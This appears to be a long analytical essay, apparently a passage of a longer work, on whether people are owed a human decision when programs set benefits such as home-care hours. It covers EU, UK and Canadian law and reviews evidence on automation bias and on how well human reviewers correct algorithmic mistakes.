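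The comparison with eBay makes the case for machines look stronger than it is. A seller who dislikes the outcome has usually lost only the price of a lamp and can sell the next one elsewhere, but Irene can't apply to another authority for help with her stairs. Coglianese's basic point doesn't depend on eBay, though. If someone can show that a program would serve applicants better in every respect they care about, it is hard to tell them that a person should decide anyway.

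Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a legal scholar, also thinks the right in European law has been a disappointment, but he draws a different lesson. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) examines the purposes people have given for the right, from accurate decisions to the protection of dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants the law to protect human agency, meaning people's power to shape and contest automated decisions, rather than rely on a "human in the loop" who takes part in each one. People would be involved before, after and above the loop. At Irene's authority, that might mean that older people help choose what the program measures, applicants can challenge its awards, and somebody has the power to switch it off. Huq could accept most of this, since it improves the system as a whole, but he would resist challenges by individuals, for the reasons he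 gives in Taylor's case.

### Accuracy at what?

A crew in Flint can check the program's prediction by digging up the pipe. Meehl's comparisons could be checked too, because a prisoner either broke his parole or didn't. There is no comparable way to check how many hours of care Irene should have had. To call a program's award more accurate than an official's, somebody must first choose an outcome to compare both with, and the program may predict that outcome very well even if it is the wrong one to use.

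An American program used patients' predicted costs to choose who got extra care. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score where the program enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra care from 17.7 per cent to 46.5 per cent.

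Checking whether the predictions came true would not have revealed this fault, because they did. The fault is therefore the best reply to the argument from accuracy. Whether officials or a program perform better depends on how somebody chooses to define success, and an institution will be tempted to choose something it already records, such as cost.

The same study also supports Huq. A doctor who looked at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the pattern, which emerged only when researchers compared the records of nearly 50,000 patients. The remedy was also a better program. When Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess of illness among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84 per cent. A right to have a human reconsider each case would probably have achieved much less. The patients had needed someone with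 the authority to ask, before the program ran, whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Decisions with no outcome to predict

Huq accepts that some decisions are unsuitable for machines. He thinks institutions shouldn't use them where there is too little data or where no measurable outcome captures what matters, such as when nobody has found a good way to measure employees' performance. He also excludes judgments with a moral element, at least for the foreseeable future. He presents these as practical limits on the technology, not as rights that people hold.

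But they may amount to a right under Huq's own proposal. If people are entitled to a well-calibrated machine decision, then a person whose case has no suitable outcome to predict can't have one, because no amount of better data would calibrate the program. Only a human decision could then respect her entitlement, so Huq's argument against a general right leaves room for a limited one, and arguably requires it. The person affected also needs to be able to claim this right herself. Otherwise, the institution that saves money by using the program will decide whether the program has gone beyond its limits.

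The boundary of such a right is hard to draw. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, called for urgent work on it in a speech at the Old Bailey. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that he wanted to establish which decisions human beings should always make, and when someone may consent to a machine's judgment instead. He thought that human judges must be central to final decisions affecting people's lives. That boundary is too broad for social care, where nearly every decision affects somebody's life.

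Huq's limits suggest a narrower case for letting machines decide. A machine is suited to setting hours of home care to the extent that the public has agreed what the hours are for. If the purpose is to prevent falls and missed meals, an authority can count both and compare its program's results with its officials'. But suppose Irene's daughter wants her to move into a nursing home because of the stairs, and Irene would rather take the risk and stay. A program could estimate her chance of another fall precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give her wish to stay.

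## Letting machines decide if a person can intervene

Most legislatures that have regulated automated decisions allow a program to decide as long as a person can intervene, so they avoid choosing between Huq and his opponents. Under such a rule, Irene Dale's authority could settle ordinary applications on the day they arrive and leave its officials more time for people like Edith Moss, whose form had no field for the neighbour she lost. The compromise is also easy to vote for, because people who disagree about whether anyone is owed a human decision can still agree on a safeguard.

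In *From digital rights to international human rights*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany lists the reasons lawmakers have given for such rules. Some fear arbitrary power or discrimination. Others object that applicants can't take part in the decision, that nobody is accountable for it, or that a program without empathy offends human dignity by dealing only with a person's "data shadow". These concerns call for different remedies, so the laws take four main forms, which would affect Irene differently.

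| Legal form | What it would mean for Irene |
|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | The program may not settle her hours alone unless an exception applies |
| Human final decision | An official must settle her hours, whatever the program recommends |
| Review on request | The program settles her hours, and an official looks again if she asks |
| Right to contest with reasons | The authority must tell her why she got seven hours and answer her objections |

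### Banning solely automated decisions

Shany finds the earliest version of the rule in a French law of 1978 on data processing and liberties. Under that law, a court could not base any judgment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, while an official or a company could use a profile but could not rely on it alone. The European Union adopted its own version in 1995 and replaced it in 2016 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

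The right has three exceptions. An institution may leave a decision to a program if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the institution must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If the program uses health data, as the one in Irene's case would, the institution also needs either her explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

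Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a ban. Shany calls it an opt-out rule, which would protect Irene only if she objected. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice took the second view in 2023. It held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle and that nobody has to invoke it, which makes this reading better for people who don't complain.

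The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most in public care, because the GDPR leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. In Germany, for example, the general code of administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only where the official would have had no discretion. The code for social benefits allows them unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. It also requires the authority to consider important facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would have missed, such as the death of Edith's neighbour, if she mentions it.

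A ban seems to express the argument from respect, since it rules out a decision that no person considered, even if the decision is accurate. The exceptions to the ban fit that argument badly. If Arthur Bell is wronged when a program refuses him without anybody having thought about him, a statute that permits the refusal doesn't make it any more respectful. The exception for consent is easier to defend, although someone who needs help to get out of bed may not feel free to withhold consent. Article 22 works better as a rule that forces institutions to provide safeguards than as a statement of what people are owed.

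A ban on "solely" automated decisions also leaves out decisions in which a person takes part. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) argues that many of the risks of discrimination are similar in these decisions, because people may follow a computer's advice blindly or use it to reduce their own responsibility.

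### When a score counts as a decision

An institution could try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having its own employee sign the refusal. The Court of Justice considered this arrangement in the SCHUFA case, its first on Article 22 (Biber, *Between Humans and Machines*, 2024). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. When OQ asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave an outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The lender didn't know how the score worked, so OQ couldn't get a full explanation from either company.

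In December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in people's protection. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

The ruling supports the argument from responsibility, because it places the legal duties on the organisation that knows how the score works. Suppose a software firm scored Irene, and her officials followed its scores in 98 cases out of 100. The firm would probably be making automated decisions, even though an official signed every letter. If they followed the scores in only 70 cases, this would be much less clear. The judgment sets no figure, and an authority that wanted to stay outside Article 22 might encourage its officials to disagree with the program now and then,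 with or without a good reason.

Dutch judges have also discounted token human involvement. Biber reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in April 2023 that the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had made automated decisions when they assigned rides, calculated prices and fraud scores, and deactivated drivers' accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court wasn't persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic.

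### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The current article begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, whereas the new text would list the circumstances in which an institution may use them. It would also allow a company to treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal objected on behalf of the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), that automation could become lawful simply because a company's business model depends on it. Companies that favour the change say it would remove doubt about what the present wording allows.

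According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the member states appeared to have removed the proposal from their first compromise text. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A summary of that position, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mentions no change to Article 22. However, a draft from June, the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), amended fourteen articles of the GDPR, and a short summary may omit some of them.

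The European Parliament had not adopted a position by then. A draft report by two of its committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text, Article 22 applies as adopted in 2016.

### Requiring a human to make the final decision

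Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government introduced in 2019 for its own departments, requires more human involvement as the possible harm increases. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines the system's impact level, from level I, where a decision's effects are brief and reversible, to level IV, where they are irreversible and perpetual. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

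This is the clearest way to give an applicant someone who is accountable for the result. It also allows for individual judgment, because an official who has to decide can consider circumstances such as a neighbour's death. It does less for accuracy, because officials may also override good awards on hunches.

Each level also applies to a whole system, so it can understate the harm to one person. A department could reasonably classify a home-care program at level II, because it can correct a wrong award at the next assessment. But if Irene falls on the stairs before then and breaks her hip, the effect on her will be neither short-term nor reversible. The directive wouldn't cover Irene even if she lived in Canada, because the provinces run home care there.

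It may also become harder to say what counts as a human final decision. *The right to human decision* warns that the distinction between human and AI decisions is already unclear and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. An official might use a program to summarise Irene's file, suggest an award and draft the reasons, then read the draft and agree with it. She would have made the final decision using only the facts the program had selected.

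Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a weaker requirement, that a person be *able* to overrule the machine. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong), and disregard or reverse the output. Under another article, organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care.

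Article 14 therefore protects people's power to override the system, but that power serves individual judgment only if somebody uses it. The article doesn't require the overseer to open Irene's file. The Act's definition of AI is also meant to exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would cover a model that predicted Irene's chance of entering a nursing home, but probably not her authority's points table, although either could leave her five hours short. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

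The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*, an interview with Domínguez de Olazábal, reports that the AI part of the Digital Omnibus is already in force and has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date is for stand-alone systems, such as those a benefits office might buy. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains that the later date is for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices.

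### Review when the applicant asks

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and then largely reversed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may make most kinds of significant decision solely by computer without meeting one of the old exceptions. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

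The old restriction still applies to sensitive data. An organisation that bases an automated decision even partly on health information needs either the person's explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. Irene's form asks about her fall and how well she can dress, so her authority would have to meet this stricter test. An office that stopped somebody's benefit after comparing their declared income with tax records might not have to meet it, although losing the benefit could hurt that person just as much.

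This form suits the argument from accuracy. Most applicants get a quick answer, and officials spend their time on the people who have something to add. But it provides respect and individual judgment only to those who ask for them, and it does not guarantee the quality of the review. An official could glance at Irene's thirteen points, confirm that they produce seven hours and close the file.

### Contesting a decision with reasons

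A right to contest with reasons obliges the institution to explain its decision and respond to the applicant's objections. The Court of Justice set out what such an explanation requires in February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated check rated her as a poor credit risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the court held that this meant an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, though it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh the competing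 interests.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe the "flipset", a tool computer scientists have developed that lists changes a person could make to alter the program's answer. It can be very useful to someone who wants a loan next year. But other researchers they discuss point out that it assumes the decision was correct, and an applicant may need to show that the data were wrong or incomplete.

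Irene's complaint is different. Her authority could truthfully tell her that two more points would have given her twelve hours, but that might tempt her to exaggerate her trouble with the stairs, and it wouldn't show her that the form leaves out who does her shopping. A complete list of the facts that counted would help her more, because she could see that her neighbour wasn't on it. She would then be contesting the rule as well as the result, and the authority would need a procedure for hearing such objections.

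Institutions don't always volunteer the reasons for their decisions, and even simple written rules don't help an applicant who can't see them. Biber describes the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, which used a rule-based system to automate decisions on home care, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits. Neither its officials nor the company that built the system gave satisfactory answers about how it decided. When a journalist asked for the source code, Trelleborg claimed it was a trade secret, but a court ruled that it was a public document.

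This form addresses more of the arguments than the others do. Giving the applicant reasons treats her as someone able to judge them, and somebody at the institution has to defend them. If she can raise a fact that the application form left out, the process also allows for individual judgment. It can improve accuracy for everyone if the authority uses successful challenges to correct the program. However, the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case applies only to automated decisions under Article 22. Oddly, the customer might have been entitled to less if an official had truly weighed the score and made the decision to refuse her. The AI Act will partly fill that gap by giving people a right to an explanation when a person bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output.

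### Does contesting a decision matter more than who made it?

Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The contributors disagreed about what contestability meant, but they saw it as a protection for individuals that requires the same processes whether a person or a program made the decision. Someone who accepts this can go further and argue that having a good way to contest a decision matters more than who made it.

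The argument for relying on challenges is that officials and programs both make mistakes, and the applicant often knows the fact that would expose one and has more reason than anyone to point it out. If the program gets nine awards in ten right, an official who repeats all its work will spend most of her time confirming correct awards, while one who hears challenges will spend more of her time on the wrong ones. On this view, Edith would be better off with a program whose awards she could overturn than with a hurried official whose decision was final.

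Much of this is right, but it assumes that Edith will contest the award. People who are ill, old or poor often have the least energy to dispute a wrong decision, even though they have the most to lose from it. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that some US states failed to notify people of automated decisions, explained them inadequately or told people too little about how to appeal. Cost, lack of time and ignorance of their rights can then stop people from going to court. The submissions came mostly from academics and companies, and Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that the people most likely to be affected were largely missing.

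Much of the protection that a human reviewer offers can be lost before she sees a case. Suppose a program makes 120 wrong awards in a year. Half of the people affected realise that something is wrong, a third of those write to the authority, and the reviewer corrects three-quarters of the awards she is asked about. So 60 people notice, 20 write and 15 get the right hours, which leaves 105 mistakes in place. A perfect reviewer would correct only five more. An award letter clear enough for all 120 people to notice the mistake would double the corrections to 30, even if people who noticed were no more likely to write and the reviewer got no better.

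The objection is therefore a reason to stop relying on complaints. An authority could automatically send every refusal or large cut to an official, much as some American states require a clinician to be involved when a health insurer refuses treatment. It could keep someone's existing hours in place until the review is over, so she doesn't lose help while she waits. It could also let a district nurse or a daughter challenge the decision for her. Lyons and colleagues also discuss Marco Almada's proposal of "contestability by design", in which a representative group of the people affected helps design the system and so catches some of its faults before anyone has to appeal.

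Automatic review is the most reliable of these for someone like Edith, but it is the most expensive, and it would use up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. It also depends on reviewers examining each case carefully, and Green's survey of oversight policies is a reason not to assume that they will.

### Is existing human rights law enough?

Shany argues that the right to a human decision is becoming a new human right. He thinks a new right is needed because a right to a human decision is hard to derive from existing rights such as privacy, freedom of expression and due process. The opposing claim is that human rights law already protects people against what is wrong with automated decisions, and that a special right against machines would add little.

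Two European cases support the opposing claim. In 1986, long before welfare offices used machine learning, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Dutch woman named Feldbrugge, whose sickness allowance had been stopped. It found a breach of her right to a fair hearing because she had been unable to see the medical experts' reports or argue against them in her appeal. That reasoning would apply equally to a program's score. In 2020, the Hague District Court ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag possible benefit cheats. The court relied on the right to respect for private life, which dates from 1950. As Biber notes, it was concerned that citizens could neither anticipate the intrusion into their private lives nor protect themselves against it. Civil-society groups brought the case, so the people SyRI might have flagged didn't have to contest anything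 themselves.

These rights protect people best against secrecy, unfair procedures and unjustified intrusion. They don't guarantee that a person will make the first decision, and a court may take years to enforce them. Existing law may be enough if Irene is owed a fair chance to challenge her seven hours, at least where the courts and legal aid work well. But if she is owed a human decision from the start, lawmakers would have to create a new right, as Shany argues.

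His main evidence that they are doing so is that many countries have adopted some version of the right, but the versions protect different things. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+, which 31 states had ratified by December 2023, prohibits a solely automated decision only if it is made without considering the person's views. Irene's authority might comply by adding a box for comments and making sure somebody reads it. Under the Canadian rule for high-impact systems, an official would have to decide her hours.

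## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

A right to human intervention improves people's care only if the reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a program sets home-care hours for 1,000 people, giving each either seven or twelve hours a week, and gets 800 of the awards right. Officials then review every award and change 150. If 90 of the changes correct mistakes and 60 introduce new ones, 830 people end up with the right hours. If those figures are reversed, 770 do, which is 30 fewer than if no one had reviewed the awards.

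The officials changed 15 per cent of the awards in both cases. An authority can easily count and publish that figure, but it does not show whether the changes improved the awards. Even in the better case, the officials left 110 of the program's 200 mistakes uncorrected.

### How the break-even point moves

Counting correct awards treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose again that leaving someone short of care is three times as bad as giving her unneeded hours. A justified increase prevents a harm of three units, while an unjustified one does a harm of one, so increases do more good than harm if more than a quarter of them are right. For cuts, the figures are reversed, and more than three-quarters must be right. In general, if under-provision is *k* times as bad as over-provision, the share of correct changes has to exceed

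1/(1 + *k*) for increases, and *k*/(1 + *k*) for cuts.

Suppose all 150 changes were increases and only 60 were right. The officials would have prevented 180 units of harm and caused 90, a clear improvement even though the number of correct awards fell to 770. If all 150 were cuts and 90 were right, they would have prevented 90 units of harm and caused 180, even though the number of correct awards rose to 830. An authority with a fixed budget should use a lower *k*, because giving one person unneeded hours leaves less care for others.

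Reviewers should intervene less often as programs improve. If a program gets 980 of 1,000 awards right, officials have only 20 mistakes to correct. If they still change 150 awards, they must make at least 130 correct ones wrong, leaving no more than 870 correct. An authority that encouraged officials to disagree with a good program just to stay outside Article 22 would therefore make the results worse.

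### What the oversight policies assume

The 41 policies in Green's survey include laws, bills and guidelines. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found no policy that required an agency to test whether people could oversee an algorithm before adopting it.

Green's first conclusion is that people can't do what these policies require of them. They reject good recommendations and accept bad ones because they are poor at telling which is which. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same risk score. Such an override isn't necessarily a mistake, since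 the judge may be less willing to accept risk, but the racial difference is much harder to defend. But Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

Green thinks the task itself is difficult. An agency adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. This is convincing when the official and the program have the same information. The official handling Edith Moss's case has an easier job, because she can catch the mistake by finding out that Edith's neighbour has died, without being better at prediction than the program. Green would answer that seeing a score changes how people weigh everything else. In experiments, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other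 considerations, often without realising it.

Green also concludes that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for being objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

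The policies also shift blame from the tool to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If reviewers were reliable, much of the reassurance these policies offer would be justified, but Green would still object to tools that he thinks no agency should use, however well supervised.

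### People and programs together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, a program alone, and the two together. The experiments were reported between January 2020 and June 2023, so the programs in them are out of date, although people have changed little since. The paper expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

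People working with a program did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the program, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46, but when the program was better, the combination did worse than the program alone, by 0.54.

In one set of experiments, a program was right 73 per cent of the time on two different tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the program, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the program. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a program's advice.

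The two sides of the ethical argument will use different comparisons. Someone who believes a person must decide will compare officials who have a program with officials who don't, and on that comparison the experiments are encouraging. Someone willing to let the program decide will compare officials who have a program with the program alone. Those results are discouraging, because officials do the most damage when the program is better than they are, which is when an authority has most reason to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not resemble ordinary work, and the results varied a great deal. A volunteer judging hotel reviews also has no equivalent of a home visit.

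*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known trial from late 2023 that is also dated now. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time. Markers who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

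All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used GPT-4. Doctors may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't test either explanation. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to argue for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had prepared the case summaries, so GPT-4 never had to interview a patient or work out which facts mattered.

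A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 doctors how they would treat the patients in five cases. This time GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes to each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The trials' results might differ because of the tasks, the information available or the scoring, so neither result settles whether a program will help an official who awards home care.

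### Following bad advice

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to fail to act because the computer raised no alarm. Researchers first described the bias in aviation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Linda Skitka and colleagues showed in 1999 that flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and checked other evidence less when they had automation.

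Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the medical evidence and acknowledges that some of it is weak. In the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a hospital's system would, so the experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

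An eye-tracking study found the other form of the bias, in which reviewers miss what the machine misses. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without a program's prompts. For cancers the program missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. Seeing no prompt on a cancer seems to have reassured them, though the study was small and included an unusually high number of program errors.

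In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from a program or a human expert. An official may therefore be as reluctant to change an award made by a colleague as one made by a computer.

A program and a person can still work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. The trial is the strongest evidence for combining the two, but it didn't test the program alone.

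Sánchez suggests that a program helps when its advice is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot on an image in a few seconds, but a doctor who gets a complete diagnosis has to repeat most of the reasoning to check it. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the findings. If it is right, a program is less likely to help in home care, where an official can properly check Irene Dale's seven hours only by assessing her again.

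### Distrusting the program without correcting it

Telling officials to be more sceptical may not help, and an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in the summer of 2023 shows why. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of twelve pairs. Some had no program to advise them, some had a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" program that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

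Participants given the generic program followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Participants without a program tended to favour women. Those with the fair program showed no such preference, and those with the generic program discriminated against women.

Yet the participants often rejected the programs' advice. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The participants distrusted both programs, but the bias of the worse one still affected their choices. Greater scepticism alone might lead officials to reject more of a program's correct awards as well as more of its mistakes, and the arithmetic at the start of this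 section depends on how many of each they reject.

### The trials of 2025 and 2026

Recent trials have tested whether doctors are better at correcting language models' mistakes now that they know more about the models and use them at work. The results so far suggest that doctors still miss mistakes even when they know this can happen.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in it had completed 20 hours of training in AI and could choose whether to consult a language model. One group got the model's normal advice, while the other got advice with serious errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The doctors who received the planted errors reasoned less accurately. Sánchez points out that because every doctor had the training,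 the trial can't show how much it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them. Being free to ignore the model, much as officials are under oversight policies, didn't fully protect them either.

More clinical training may protect reviewers better against automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation from 2026, found that participants with the higher of two levels of radiology training had about 90 per cent lower odds of automation bias. The study had only about 20 participants, who worked from written descriptions instead of images. In the mammogram experiment, more experienced readers were also less prone to the bias, though even the very experienced ones often followed wrong advice.

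In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from September 2026, doctors received a model's suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient. This is closer to a home visit than a written case is, because the person receiving the advice can still look for new facts. The researchers again saw signs of overreliance. They also note recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have training in AI or a way of working designed for collaboration.

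Using a program for a long time may also make people worse at checking it. Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced a program that points out possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations done without the program, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before it was introduced, and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. A change in the mix of patients could explain the fall, and nobody has shown that it lasts. If the program did cause the fall, an authority that relies on its officials' judgment as a safeguard may slowly weaken that judgment by having them use such a program.

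Research also lags behind the technology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, published in April 2026, still used GPT-4. Today's models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer to correct, and the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that reviewers who are less accurate than the program will make its results worse. This prediction applies mainly to reviewers who have no information that the program lacks.

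### What helps a reviewer

The most promising condition for correcting a program's mistakes is that the reviewer has information the program lacks. The emergency doctors whom Alur and colleagues studied seem to have used something that the risk score left out, and Edith's official would also have such information once she had asked who helps with washing. It also helps if reviewers form a view before seeing the program's. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision first. An authority could have its officials write down an award and the reason for it before they see the program's number.

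All this takes time, but there is little direct evidence that more time improves review. Doctors in the management trial were slower and performed better with GPT-4, but nobody knows whether the extra two minutes caused the improvement. Still, an official who has four minutes for Edith's file can't telephone her.

She also needs the authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a program must not harm her career, as it does if managers judge staff by how many files they close. But authority is not enough, because most of the judges and police officers in Green's evidence had it. Some people also don't want to use it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

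The same participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions turned out well. Home care has the same problem, since an official who confirms Irene's seven hours may never hear that she fell in February. Practice alone doesn't make up for this. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Training that includes cases known to be wrong would at least let officials see which mistakes they miss.

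Explaining a program's advice has had mixed results. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, and neither did telling people how confident the program was. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong advice. The April 2026 study found that the format of an explanation affected doctors' accuracy, so explanations in a good format may help even though explanations in general have not.

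Reviewers who see one case at a time cannot detect some faults, such as the one Obermeyer's team found. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw the alerts one at a time had not recognised how poorly the program performed.

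### Showing in advance that review works

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision before adopting it. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could introduce the algorithm only after experiments showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would test it with laypeople, then with its own staff, and keep monitoring it during use. The agency would also have to publish its reasons and get approval from the public or an elected body, much as city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must ask the council before they use surveillance technology.

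Researchers in other fields have reached a similar view. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control and says that evaluators need to test directly when it happens, how well it works and how it can fail.

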